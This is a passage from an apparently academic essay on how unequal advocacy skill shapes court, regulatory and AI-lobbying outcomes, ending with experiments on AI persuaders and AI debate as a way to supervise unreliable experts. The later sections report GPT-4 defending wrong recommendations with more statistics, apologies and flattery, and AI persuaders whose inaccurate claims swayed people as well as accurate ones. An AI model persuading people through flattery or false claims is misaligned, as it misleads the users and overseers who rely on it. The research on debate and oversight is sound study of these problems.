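A judge who gathers the facts herself should depend less on what the parties bring. In the Massachusetts unemployment system, for example, an official collects documents from the worker and the employer before making a first decision, which either side can appeal. At the appeal hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, student representatives had less to do because the judge reviewed those documents, began the questioning of every witness, and did not apply the rule against hearsay. Some judges also put off reading written arguments until they had drafted their decisions, because they feared confusing what a representative expected the evidence to show with what the witnesses had said.

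The Housing Court was also active, but largely by encouraging settlement. The parties almost always met a court employee called a housing specialist before they saw the judge. The specialist investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still didn't settle, the judge usually pressed them to do so. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had any hearing of evidence. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that this procedure may have limited what lawyers could do.

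These two null results fit the laboratory finding that an active investigator helps most when a party does not know what to ask. But they do not show that active judges reach better decisions, because a lawyer may make no difference either when the judge has already found what the lawyer would have found or when the judge will not listen. In Gotham, the juvenile court where an offer of a lawyer had no effect, Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that informal, judge-centred proceedings discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights, such as the rights to remain silent and to question witnesses.

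Simple procedures alone do not remove the advantage of having a lawyer. Arbitration is usually less formal than a trial, yet the gap between having the only lawyer and facing the only lawyer was 52 points in New Jersey and 58 in Pittsburgh. In a pooled analysis, Sandefur found that lawyers made the most difference where the procedure was simple by a lawyer's standards. A lawyer can easily send the right form to the right office on time, but a tenant who fails to do so may lose a good case. *Do Lawyers Matter?* (Poppe and Rachlinski, 2016) found that people with lawyers tended to do better across many areas of law, including small claims and government benefits, where procedures are meant to be accessible. Most of the studies behind both reviews compared people who had lawyers with people who did not, so selection may have affected the results.

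Who gathers the facts may matter more than how formal the hearing is. New Jersey's arbitrators relied on material that the two sides exchanged at a series of hearings, while the unemployment judge started with a file that her agency had compiled. We cannot tell from these trials whether that difference mattered, because the proceedings also differed in the clients, the lawyers and the law. A proper test would randomly assign each case an active or passive judge and more or less legal help, then check whether lawyers made less difference before the active judges.

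An active judge also makes the outcome depend more on her own competence and independence. If she misunderstands the trade or trusts the local employer, no advocate is well placed to correct her. Parties may then argue over who chooses the judge or what goes into the official file.

### A lawyer for each side, or for neither

Courts and legislatures usually respond to unequal advocacy by giving the weaker side a lawyer. In 1963, the United States Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer to defendants who face serious criminal charges and cannot afford one. There is no general right to a free lawyer in American civil cases such as evictions. The New Jersey figures suggest that equal representation can work, since employers won 45 percent of the time when both sides had lawyers and 41 percent when neither did. In Pittsburgh, plaintiffs got 65 percent of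 their claims when both sides had lawyers and 60 percent when neither did.

These pairs of figures show that the two advantages roughly cancelled each other, but not that the decisions were right. If arbitrators consistently misjudge what a police officer's work is worth, adding a lawyer on each side may leave the average award just as wrong as before. Having a lawyer also doesn't guarantee that a side is as well represented as its opponent. Philadelphia gave every poor murder defendant a lawyer, but the results depended heavily on which kind of lawyer the defendant got.

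Matching the other side's lawyer is also expensive, and it tends to escalate. In New Jersey, when the offers are 2 percentage points apart, raising the chance of winning by 25 percentage points is worth about half a percentage point of pay. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that each permanent percentage point is worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, and that legal fees are about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. On those figures, a union needs a dispute covering at most about 5 officers to recover its legal fees, and an employer needs one covering at most about 15. Each side therefore does better by hiring a lawyer whatever the other does, but if both hire one, they pay up to $20,000 between them for much the same result as if neither had.

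This is the prisoner's dilemma of the paper's title, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. The share of cases in which both parties had lawyers rose from 30 percent in 1978 to 67 percent in 1990–1995. The plaintiffs in Pittsburgh faced the same dilemma. When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs kept about 43 percent of what they claimed, assuming they paid their lawyers the customary third of the award. When neither side had a lawyer, they kept 60 percent. Plaintiffs without a lawyer got only 24 percent when the defendant had one.

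Some unions and employers agree to resolve certain complaints through "expedited arbitration," which usually bars lawyers on both sides and sets no precedent. Without a precedent at stake, an employer that expects a hundred similar complaints has less reason to spend heavily on winning this one. Banning lawyers doesn't make the two sides equally skilled, though, because the company can still send a personnel manager who has handled fifty of these cases, while the worker is probably handling her first.

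### Parties who will be back

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, argued that the difference in the parties' experience matters more than the quality of their lawyers. Galanter contrasted "repeat players", such as insurers, landlords and government agencies, with "one-shotters", such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse. Repeat players know how the process works and can write their contracts with a future dispute in mind. They get to know the officials, and they can accept losing one case to do better over many. Giving a one-shotter an equally good lawyer removes only some of these advantages.

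Repeat players can try to shape the rules, and this advantage matters most to Galanter's argument. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 similar claims a year worth £2,000 each, and an appeal court might read the law in a way that adds 10 percent to every payment. That ruling would cost the insurer £200,000 a year. If one claimant has an especially strong case for that reading, the insurer can offer her £10,000 to settle. That is five times what she asked for, so she has little reason to refuse, and she has no financial stake in the other 999 claims. The insurer then takes a weaker case to the appeal court. The judges may decide it correctly on the facts and arguments before them and still set a rule that favours the insurer in all later cases.

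Later tests gave mixed results. Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined nearly 6,000 cases that 16 state supreme courts decided between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties, such as governments and large businesses, had an overall advantage of only about 5 percent. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) accounted for the justices' political leanings and found little sign that wealthier or more experienced parties did better in the United States Supreme Court.

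However, counting wins is a weak test of Galanter's claim about rules, because the count leaves out cases that a repeat player settles to avoid a bad precedent. A repeat player that had already obtained favourable rules might also win no more than half of its remaining cases, since its opponents would bring only those they could win under the rules. Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, studied how early case law developed under an American statute that gives workers family and medical leave. She argued that employers could settle the strong claims and leave courts to write their opinions in the weaker ones. Workers might then win money in individual disputes while the case law became less favourable to them.

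Galanter thought that organising one-shotters into lasting groups would do more than giving each a lawyer, because a group can also plan across many cases. The New Jersey unions fit this idea, as repeat players representing individual officers. They used lawyers in 83 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for employers. Employers seem to have learned from experience, since those new to arbitration used a lawyer 57 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those with at least four earlier cases.

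### AI help for people without lawyers

AI could make it much cheaper to match the other side's legal help, since a tenant who cannot pay for 12 hours of a lawyer's time can now get legal drafting at little or no cost. But early evidence from American courts is discouraging. Among plaintiffs without lawyers in Cohen-Sasson's study of federal filings, those whose complaints looked AI-drafted won no more often than the rest.

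The District Court trial suggests why better documents may not be enough. In the comparison group, lawyers helped tenants fill in their formal answers and their requests for the landlord's evidence during a session of two to three hours. Most of these tenants demanded a jury, and they filed an average of 0.81 motions each, far more than tenants with full representation did in the Housing Court. Yet 62 percent of them lost their homes, compared with 34 percent of those offered a lawyer. Those lawyers could also negotiate, appear in court and make the threat of a trial believable. An AI system can now draft a tenant's papers and advise her on negotiation, but she may still have to face the landlord's lawyer in the corridor herself.

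Lawyers can use AI tools too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which AI tools made law students faster and improved much of their work. If AI helps both sides about equally, the New Jersey results suggest that outcomes will change little on average. If it helps the untrained side more, the gap will narrow, most of all in proceedings that are decided mainly on written documents and where the other side has no lawyer either.

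The repeat player may also benefit more from AI tools. A landlord with 500 flats could record which arguments and settlement offers worked before each judge and have an AI system use those records in the next case. A tenant facing her first eviction may use the same AI system, but she has no such records to give it.

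## Regulators who rely on the regulated for their information

A court can ask both sides for evidence, but a regulator often has to get most of its facts from the company it regulates. Nobody else knows as much about how the company's factory runs or, if it is a bank, how often its borrowers default. A company with better experts can therefore influence the regulator's decision without offering anyone money or a job.

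### Two ways to capture a regulator

The older theory of capture is about political power. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Industries can get such rules by lobbying, financing campaigns and offering jobs to politicians who leave office (ProMarket, 2021). Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", but people now use it for agencies that serve an industry instead of the public.

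Information capture is a regulator's dependence on the regulated party for the facts and analysis it uses to make decisions. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term more narrowly, for the control a party gains by supplying far more information than others can process. American agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, with no limit on length. Groups with little money drop out as the file grows, which can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry.

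Information capture is the only kind of capture that bears directly on argument. An official who hopes for a job at the company will approve its application however badly the company argues for it, while an honest official who relies on the company's analysis may change her mind when it hires better analysts. But in Wagner's account, information capture can also work without persuasion, because a party can win by exhausting its opponents.

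Officials may also agree with a company before it makes its case. Engstrom (2013) describes theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators gradually come to think like the industry. Researchers who find that companies get what they ask for therefore have to consider at least three explanations: better argument, sheer volume and prior agreement.

It is also possible that the companies were right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often treat a plausible story of capture as proof. For example, in 1892 a railway lawyer predicted in a letter that the new railway commission would come to side with the railways. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, though it shows only what one man expected. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler's review of the book, Carpenter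 and Moss require evidence that regulators abandoned the public interest at the industry's urging. They admit that probably no case meets this test without controversy, because people disagree about what the public interest is.

### Who talks to the agency before the draft appears

American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and issue a final version that responds to the significant comments. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traced 90 rules on toxic air pollution through this process. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued them between 1994 and 2009 for industries such as boat building and coke ovens.

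Most of the contact came before the public saw a draft. At this stage, the EPA recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The EPA and the companies also exchanged about 86 formal communications per rule over requests for technical data. The agency needed the companies' help because the law required it to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry. Once the draft was out, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4.

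The EPA then made about 13 significant changes to the average draft, and 83 percent of them weakened it. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. These figures imply that roughly 16 of the 22 issues in an average rule were requests to weaken it and 6 were requests to strengthen it. If the EPA had accepted two thirds of both kinds, about 73 percent of the changes would still have weakened the rule. Most of the imbalance therefore came from the larger number of requests to weaken rules, and less of it from their higher success rate.

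Bribes and job offers are an unlikely explanation, since the EPA has a reputation for resisting them. Prior agreement is harder to rule out, because the draft may already have contained much of what industry wanted and no earlier version exists for comparison. Alternatively, the EPA may have made its drafts extra strict because it expected to make concessions, though Wagner and colleagues doubt this. The EPA rarely named the people behind each request, so the researchers assumed in the coding that industry wanted the weaker rules. They also couldn't measure how much each change mattered, and the coders often disagreed about changes that strengthened a rule.

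Environmental groups did much better when there was little to argue about. Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73 percent of these rules by a deadline, probably after these groups sued. To win such a suit, a group only has to show that the agency missed a date set by law. But the deadlines did not settle what the rules should say, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that the hurry may have made the EPA more dependent on industry's information.

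### Better comments or longer ones

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from several agencies. They found that business commenters, but not others, influenced the final rules. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. A company's letter is no better argued because other companies also write, so this result suggests that numbers or unanimity matter as well as quality. However, more businesses may write when they have a strong case.

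Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, tried to measure the quality of comments more directly. They collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and linked 52,672 of them to organisations of known wealth. They estimated a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten words or more that appeared in the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. They estimated its sophistication by counting financial terms and legal citations.

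Wealthier companies wrote more sophisticated comments and had more success. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule. Among publicly traded companies, the sophistication of their comments accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and reported lobbying costs accounted for little.

Longer comments could produce much the same result as better-argued ones. A comment twice as long will tend to contain twice as many financial terms and more phrases that could match the final rule. The published rule also includes the agency's explanation of its decisions, so a passage that the agency repeats only to reject could count as a success. The figures on lobbying costs are incomplete too. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter 2024) shows that many powerful advocates can classify their work as legal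 practice and avoid reporting it.

Skill can sometimes make up for a lack of wealth. One of the highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, an activist group that persuaded the Securities and Exchange Commission to extend a trading rule from banks to their top employees. An agency could test this more rigorously by offering expert drafting help to randomly chosen groups and seeing whether it adopted more of their proposals.

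*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while well-funded groups sent enormous ones that seemed designed for use in later lawsuits. Such a comment can succeed without persuading the official, who may change the rule to avoid losing in court.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking regulation offers a better test of the regulated party's information, because researchers can compare banks' predictions with what happened. A bank's capital is the funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum, and banks usually want to hold less because they find capital expensive.

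Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, an international standard for bank capital, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to an ordinary company, however risky the company was. A bank therefore had a reason to choose the riskier of two borrowers, which would pay more interest and need no more capital. Basel II (2004) tried to correct this by letting large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, once a supervisor had approved them. The capital required for each euro lent to a company was:

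K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

PD is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, LGD is the share of the loan the bank then loses, R measures how far borrowers tend to default together, and M adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the normal distribution and G is its inverse. The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years, then subtracts the losses expected in an average year. In the more advanced version of the approach, banks estimated both PD and LGD.

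The table applies the formula to €1 billion of company loans with an average length of two and a half years, assuming that the bank loses 45 percent of any loan that defaults.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly default rate | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €56 million |
| 1% | €74 million |
| 1.5% | €84 million |
| 2% | €92 million |
| Any estimate, under the fixed weight | €80 million |

If the true default rate is 1.5 percent, a bank that reports 1 percent needs about €10 million less capital, and one that reports 0.5 percent needs nearly €30 million less. The supervisor will find it hard to prove such an estimate wrong. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 1 percent chance of defaulting in a given year, the bank expects 10 defaults, but 15 or more will occur in about 8 percent of years even if the borrowers default independently. A bank that has 15 defaults can blame bad luck or a recession.

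*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, tests banks' estimates of default risk against German loan records. German supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so a bank often had some loans under its models and others still under fixed weights. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under models, yet those loans defaulted more often. An earlier version of the paper put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the true risk.

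Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the financial crisis hit both groups of loans. Banks did not move loans to the models at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but that would not explain why the banks reported the riskier group as safer. Honest disagreement about how to model risk probably plays some part in general. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, reported that when 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 percent to as little as 8 or as much as 12.

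Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche (2014) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that reported risk fell after supervisors approved a bank's models. It fell more at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where the supervisor had many such banks to oversee. Overstretched supervisors may have been unable to check the models, as Wagner's theory would predict, so these results do not show that the banks' experts out-argued the supervisors face to face.

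### A cruder limit that leaves less to argue about

After the financial crisis, Basel III added a leverage ratio, which requires high-quality capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. This limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement through its own risk models. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and must also hold capital equal to 8.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If its models give an average risk weight of 50 percent, it needs €4.25 billion. If it persuades the supervisor to accept a model with an average weight of 20 percent, the risk-based requirement falls to €1.7 billion, but the leverage ratio still requires €3 billion. Once the average weight is below about 35 percent, lowering it further does not reduce the capital the bank must hold.

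The leverage ratio is cruder than the risk-weighted ratio, but it can also be more accurate. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England looked at about 100 large banks as they stood just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio helped to predict which of them would fail, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. However, banks weren't yet managing their business to meet an international leverage limit, and a measure may become less informative once banks manage to it.

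The leverage ratio also brings back the problem that Basel II tried to solve. A bank at the limit can replace €1 billion of safe government bonds with risky loans without needing more capital under this rule. Michael Grill and two colleagues studied European banks and found that those close to the limit did take somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset this. Some banks also shrank their balance sheets just before reporting dates, and the Basel Committee warned them about this in 2018. Regulators can counter this by using daily averages.

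Banks can still argue about what counts as an exposure and how high the limit should be. In April 2020, to ease strains in the bond market, the Federal Reserve let large American banking groups leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of the calculation for a year. The banks wanted an extension, but the exemption expired on schedule. In November 2025, American regulators relaxed the stricter version of the ratio for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged these banks from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. That argument may well be right, but accepting it once lowered the requirement for all of those banks, whereas a convincing risk model helps only the bank that uses it.

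### A drug that failed one test and passed another

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how an argument can shift from what the evidence shows to which test to apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a company to choose its main measure of success before a trial begins, so that it can't search the results for something favourable. It has also traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in any one trial, it will appear to work in at least one of two trials 4.9 percent of the time, but in both only 0.06 percent.

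The drug's maker, Biogen, ran two trials with about 1,640 patients each. In both, the main measure was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Biogen stopped the trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data then showed that patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on a placebo in one trial, but 2 percent more in the other. Biogen argued that too few patients in the unsuccessful trial had received the full dose for long enough.

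FDA officials worked closely with Biogen on how to interpret these results. Congressional investigators later reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year starting in July 2019. The agency and the company jointly wrote a briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. In November 2020, the FDA asked the advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

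In June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through its accelerated pathway, which allows approval when a drug changes something in the body that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Yet at the advisers' meeting, the FDA had said that it was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Fixing the measure in advance had limited what Biogen could claim about its trials, but officials could still choose a pathway in which that measure did not decide approval.

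The congressional report, published in December 2022, called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had by then limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

The FDA had the full trial data, so a shortage of information does not explain the approval. One of its own statisticians concluded that the data did not show the drug worked. Close collaboration may have led the other officials to see the results as Biogen did, which would fit the cultural capture that Engstrom describes. But some of them may have believed in the amyloid theory from the start, and patients' groups also pressed for approval. The theory had some basis, since another drug that removes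 amyloid, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a later trial. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 115 contacts are a reason to investigate but do not prove capture.

### How AI companies influence the rules

The evidence on AI companies is mostly about their access to rule-makers, and rarely shows whether their arguments changed a decision. In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 9 managing the information policymakers receive. These are likely routes of influence, but the interviews did not measure their effects.

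European AI rules leave many details to technical standards and a code of practice, and companies have had a large role in both. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied 55 percent of the 143 members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards. It also reported that the leading developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while most other participants had fewer ways to contribute. As with the EPA's early contacts, evidence of unequal access does not show which passages companies changed or whether the changes were improvements.

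The record of California's driverless car rules shows that the department narrowed its "disengagement" reports after commenters asked it to. But officials may have doubted the value of the old reports before they received any comments.

Campaign spending makes influence even harder to trace. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. Technology companies and their trade groups argued against it. Over the following months, Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, announced more than $100 million for election campaigns and named Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and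 from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The governor may have found the companies' arguments convincing, worried about the money, or preferred California's approach all along. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by comparing the changes companies requested in public with the changes legislators made, and checking whether companies did equally well on bills that attracted no campaign spending.

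## Experiments with AI persuaders and AI debaters

The advocates in these courts and agencies were nearly all people. To measure how much better an AI advocate might be, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations online without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

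In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who supported it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
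| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that chance could explain. No individual, coached or not, did better than the average AI system.

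In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Canvassers from a firm that had been fundraising for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These results measure a gap in skill, not how often a skilled advocate can win a false case. Nobody argued the other side, and researchers cannot mark policy opinions as right or wrong. They could check the persuaders' factual claims, however, and participants were very poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. In the contest function, t (the help that truth gives) would therefore be close to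 1 for a listener who hears only one side.

### Limits on length and speed

The champion debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Those systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

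The researchers think AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it makes. The limits cut this number from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and still tied with AI systems that made more than twice as many.

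Limits on length or speed are attractive because an official can apply them without knowing which side is right. Courts already use page limits and equal speaking times, and this experiment is some evidence that such limits can reduce a large advantage. However, the people who tied with the slowed AI were champions who had done 16 hours of paid research and received extra coaching. Random members of the public moved opinion about 5 points less than the slowed AI did. A word limit might bring a landlord's AI down to the level of an excellent human advocate, but a tenant arguing for herself would still be well behind.

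Advocates can also respond to a word limit by fitting more claims into the same number of words. Judging from the averages, the unrestricted systems made about 1.9 claims per 100 words and the restricted ones about 3.4, so cutting the words by roughly 80 percent removed only about two thirds of the claims.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so we cannot tell which mattered. This makes a practical difference for a regulator, who can limit the length of a permit application but gains nothing by limiting how fast the company writes it, since the company has months to prepare. If AI persuades people partly by replying before they can think of objections, giving the regulator a few days between messages would help more.

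Limits also keep out true and useful claims. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower. An official who has to understand a complicated machine may need far more than the roughly 350 words that the slowed AI wrote in a typical conversation. If she allows extra pages for complicated machines, companies will argue about whether their machines qualify.

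Another approach is to warn the listener. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short warnings reduced AI's effect on people's views by 48 percent. Labels saying only that AI wrote the message have reduced it less. But a warning that halved the effect of every AI argument would also weaken the sound ones, so a check that used it would be less sensitive to argument but not necessarily more accurate.

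### The dispute over real-world effects

Some researchers doubt that these laboratory effects carry over to elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, and compares the cost of persuading voters with chatbots to the cost of ordinary campaigning. An experiment that pays people to chat for 14 minutes ensures that they receive the message. If only 2 percent of voters would finish such a conversation without being paid, and it moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion would shift by 0.2 points.

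Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They say such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also cite *Easy to produce, hard to persuade* (2026), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, when they note that AI does not obviously overcome people's existing attitudes or limited attention. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that the participants in Chen and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI for scientific purposes, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

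People also seem to move less on questions where they already have firm views. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Six minutes with a chatbot that favoured the other candidate moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI moved people 13 or 14 points on policy, although those conversations were longer and the systems newer.

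Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and donate money. But the AI's effects on attitudes were not correlated with its effects on behaviour. Supplying information worked best for changing attitudes, though it showed no such advantage for changing behaviour. We therefore cannot infer how an official will vote on a permit from how far an argument moves her opinion on a 100-point scale.

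Two of the sceptics' points apply less to officials than to voters. A voter can close the chat window, but an official usually has to read the application. A permit can also stay in force after the official who granted it is no longer persuaded, so an effect that lasts a week may be enough. Officials have other protections, such as expertise, colleagues and time. But AI still led human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

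Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the study that comes closest to testing officials at work. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which clothing brand a fictitious company should invest in. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it with more statistics, and then with apologies and flattery, instead of correcting it. GPT-4 is now an old system, and Walsh does not say how many consultants ended up with a worse answer as a result. Still, the study suggests that asking an AI system to justify itself can give it another chance to persuade.

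### One adviser or two

The consultants are in a similar position to the expert in what researchers call consultancy, where one expert argues for one answer and the judge may question the expert before deciding. In most experiments, researchers randomly assign the expert the right or the wrong answer, so a judge who always sides with the expert will be right half the time. A permit hearing with no opponent is similar, except that the applicant chooses its own side. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for AI debate, where two experts argue for opposite answers.

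Checking an AI system's claims outside the chat, as the researchers in Walsh's account recommend, may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 British freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers could research the answers online, and half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its work. GPT-4's research questions did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

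A second expert can help by finding what the first leaves out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with human experts, mostly student debaters, who had read a science fiction story. The judges had not read it and could see only the experts' arguments and short verified quotations. They answered questions about the story correctly 84 percent of the time after a debate between two experts and 74 percent after a consultancy with one, and the debates were about a third shorter.

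The judges' mistakes suggest how the arguers' skill would affect each procedure. In 46 percent of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In 52 percent of the mistakes after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant might do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate did no better than consultancy.

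Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, soon found that debate between AI systems did help weaker judges on the same kind of task, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters could. AI judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine, but they clearly did better than judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

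Kenton and colleagues also let the AI expert choose which answer to defend, as a permit applicant would. In consultancy, the judge believed the expert just as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When the expert faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

In nearly all of these debates, the two sides had advocates of similar ability, and AI debaters were usually copies of the same system. This is by design, but it means the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when one side argues far better. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but the honest and dishonest debaters had both improved. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, likewise found a correlation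 of 0.89 between how often a debating strategy won and how accurate the judge was, but they measured accuracy with the same strategy on both sides. Neither result shows what would happen if only the dishonest debater improved.

If an honest debater beats an equally skilled liar 84 percent of the time, as in the student debates, then t in the contest function is a little over 5. With that value, the honest debater's chance of winning would fall to about 64 percent against a liar who argued three times as effectively, and to about 37 percent against one who argued nine times as effectively. These are rough estimates that depend on the contest function being right, which the student debates didn't test.

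### When one debater has the advantage

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a debate in which one side argues better than the other. They had AI systems argue about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a tendency to trust longer or more technical answers. The story's facts stayed the same, although the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for getting it right.

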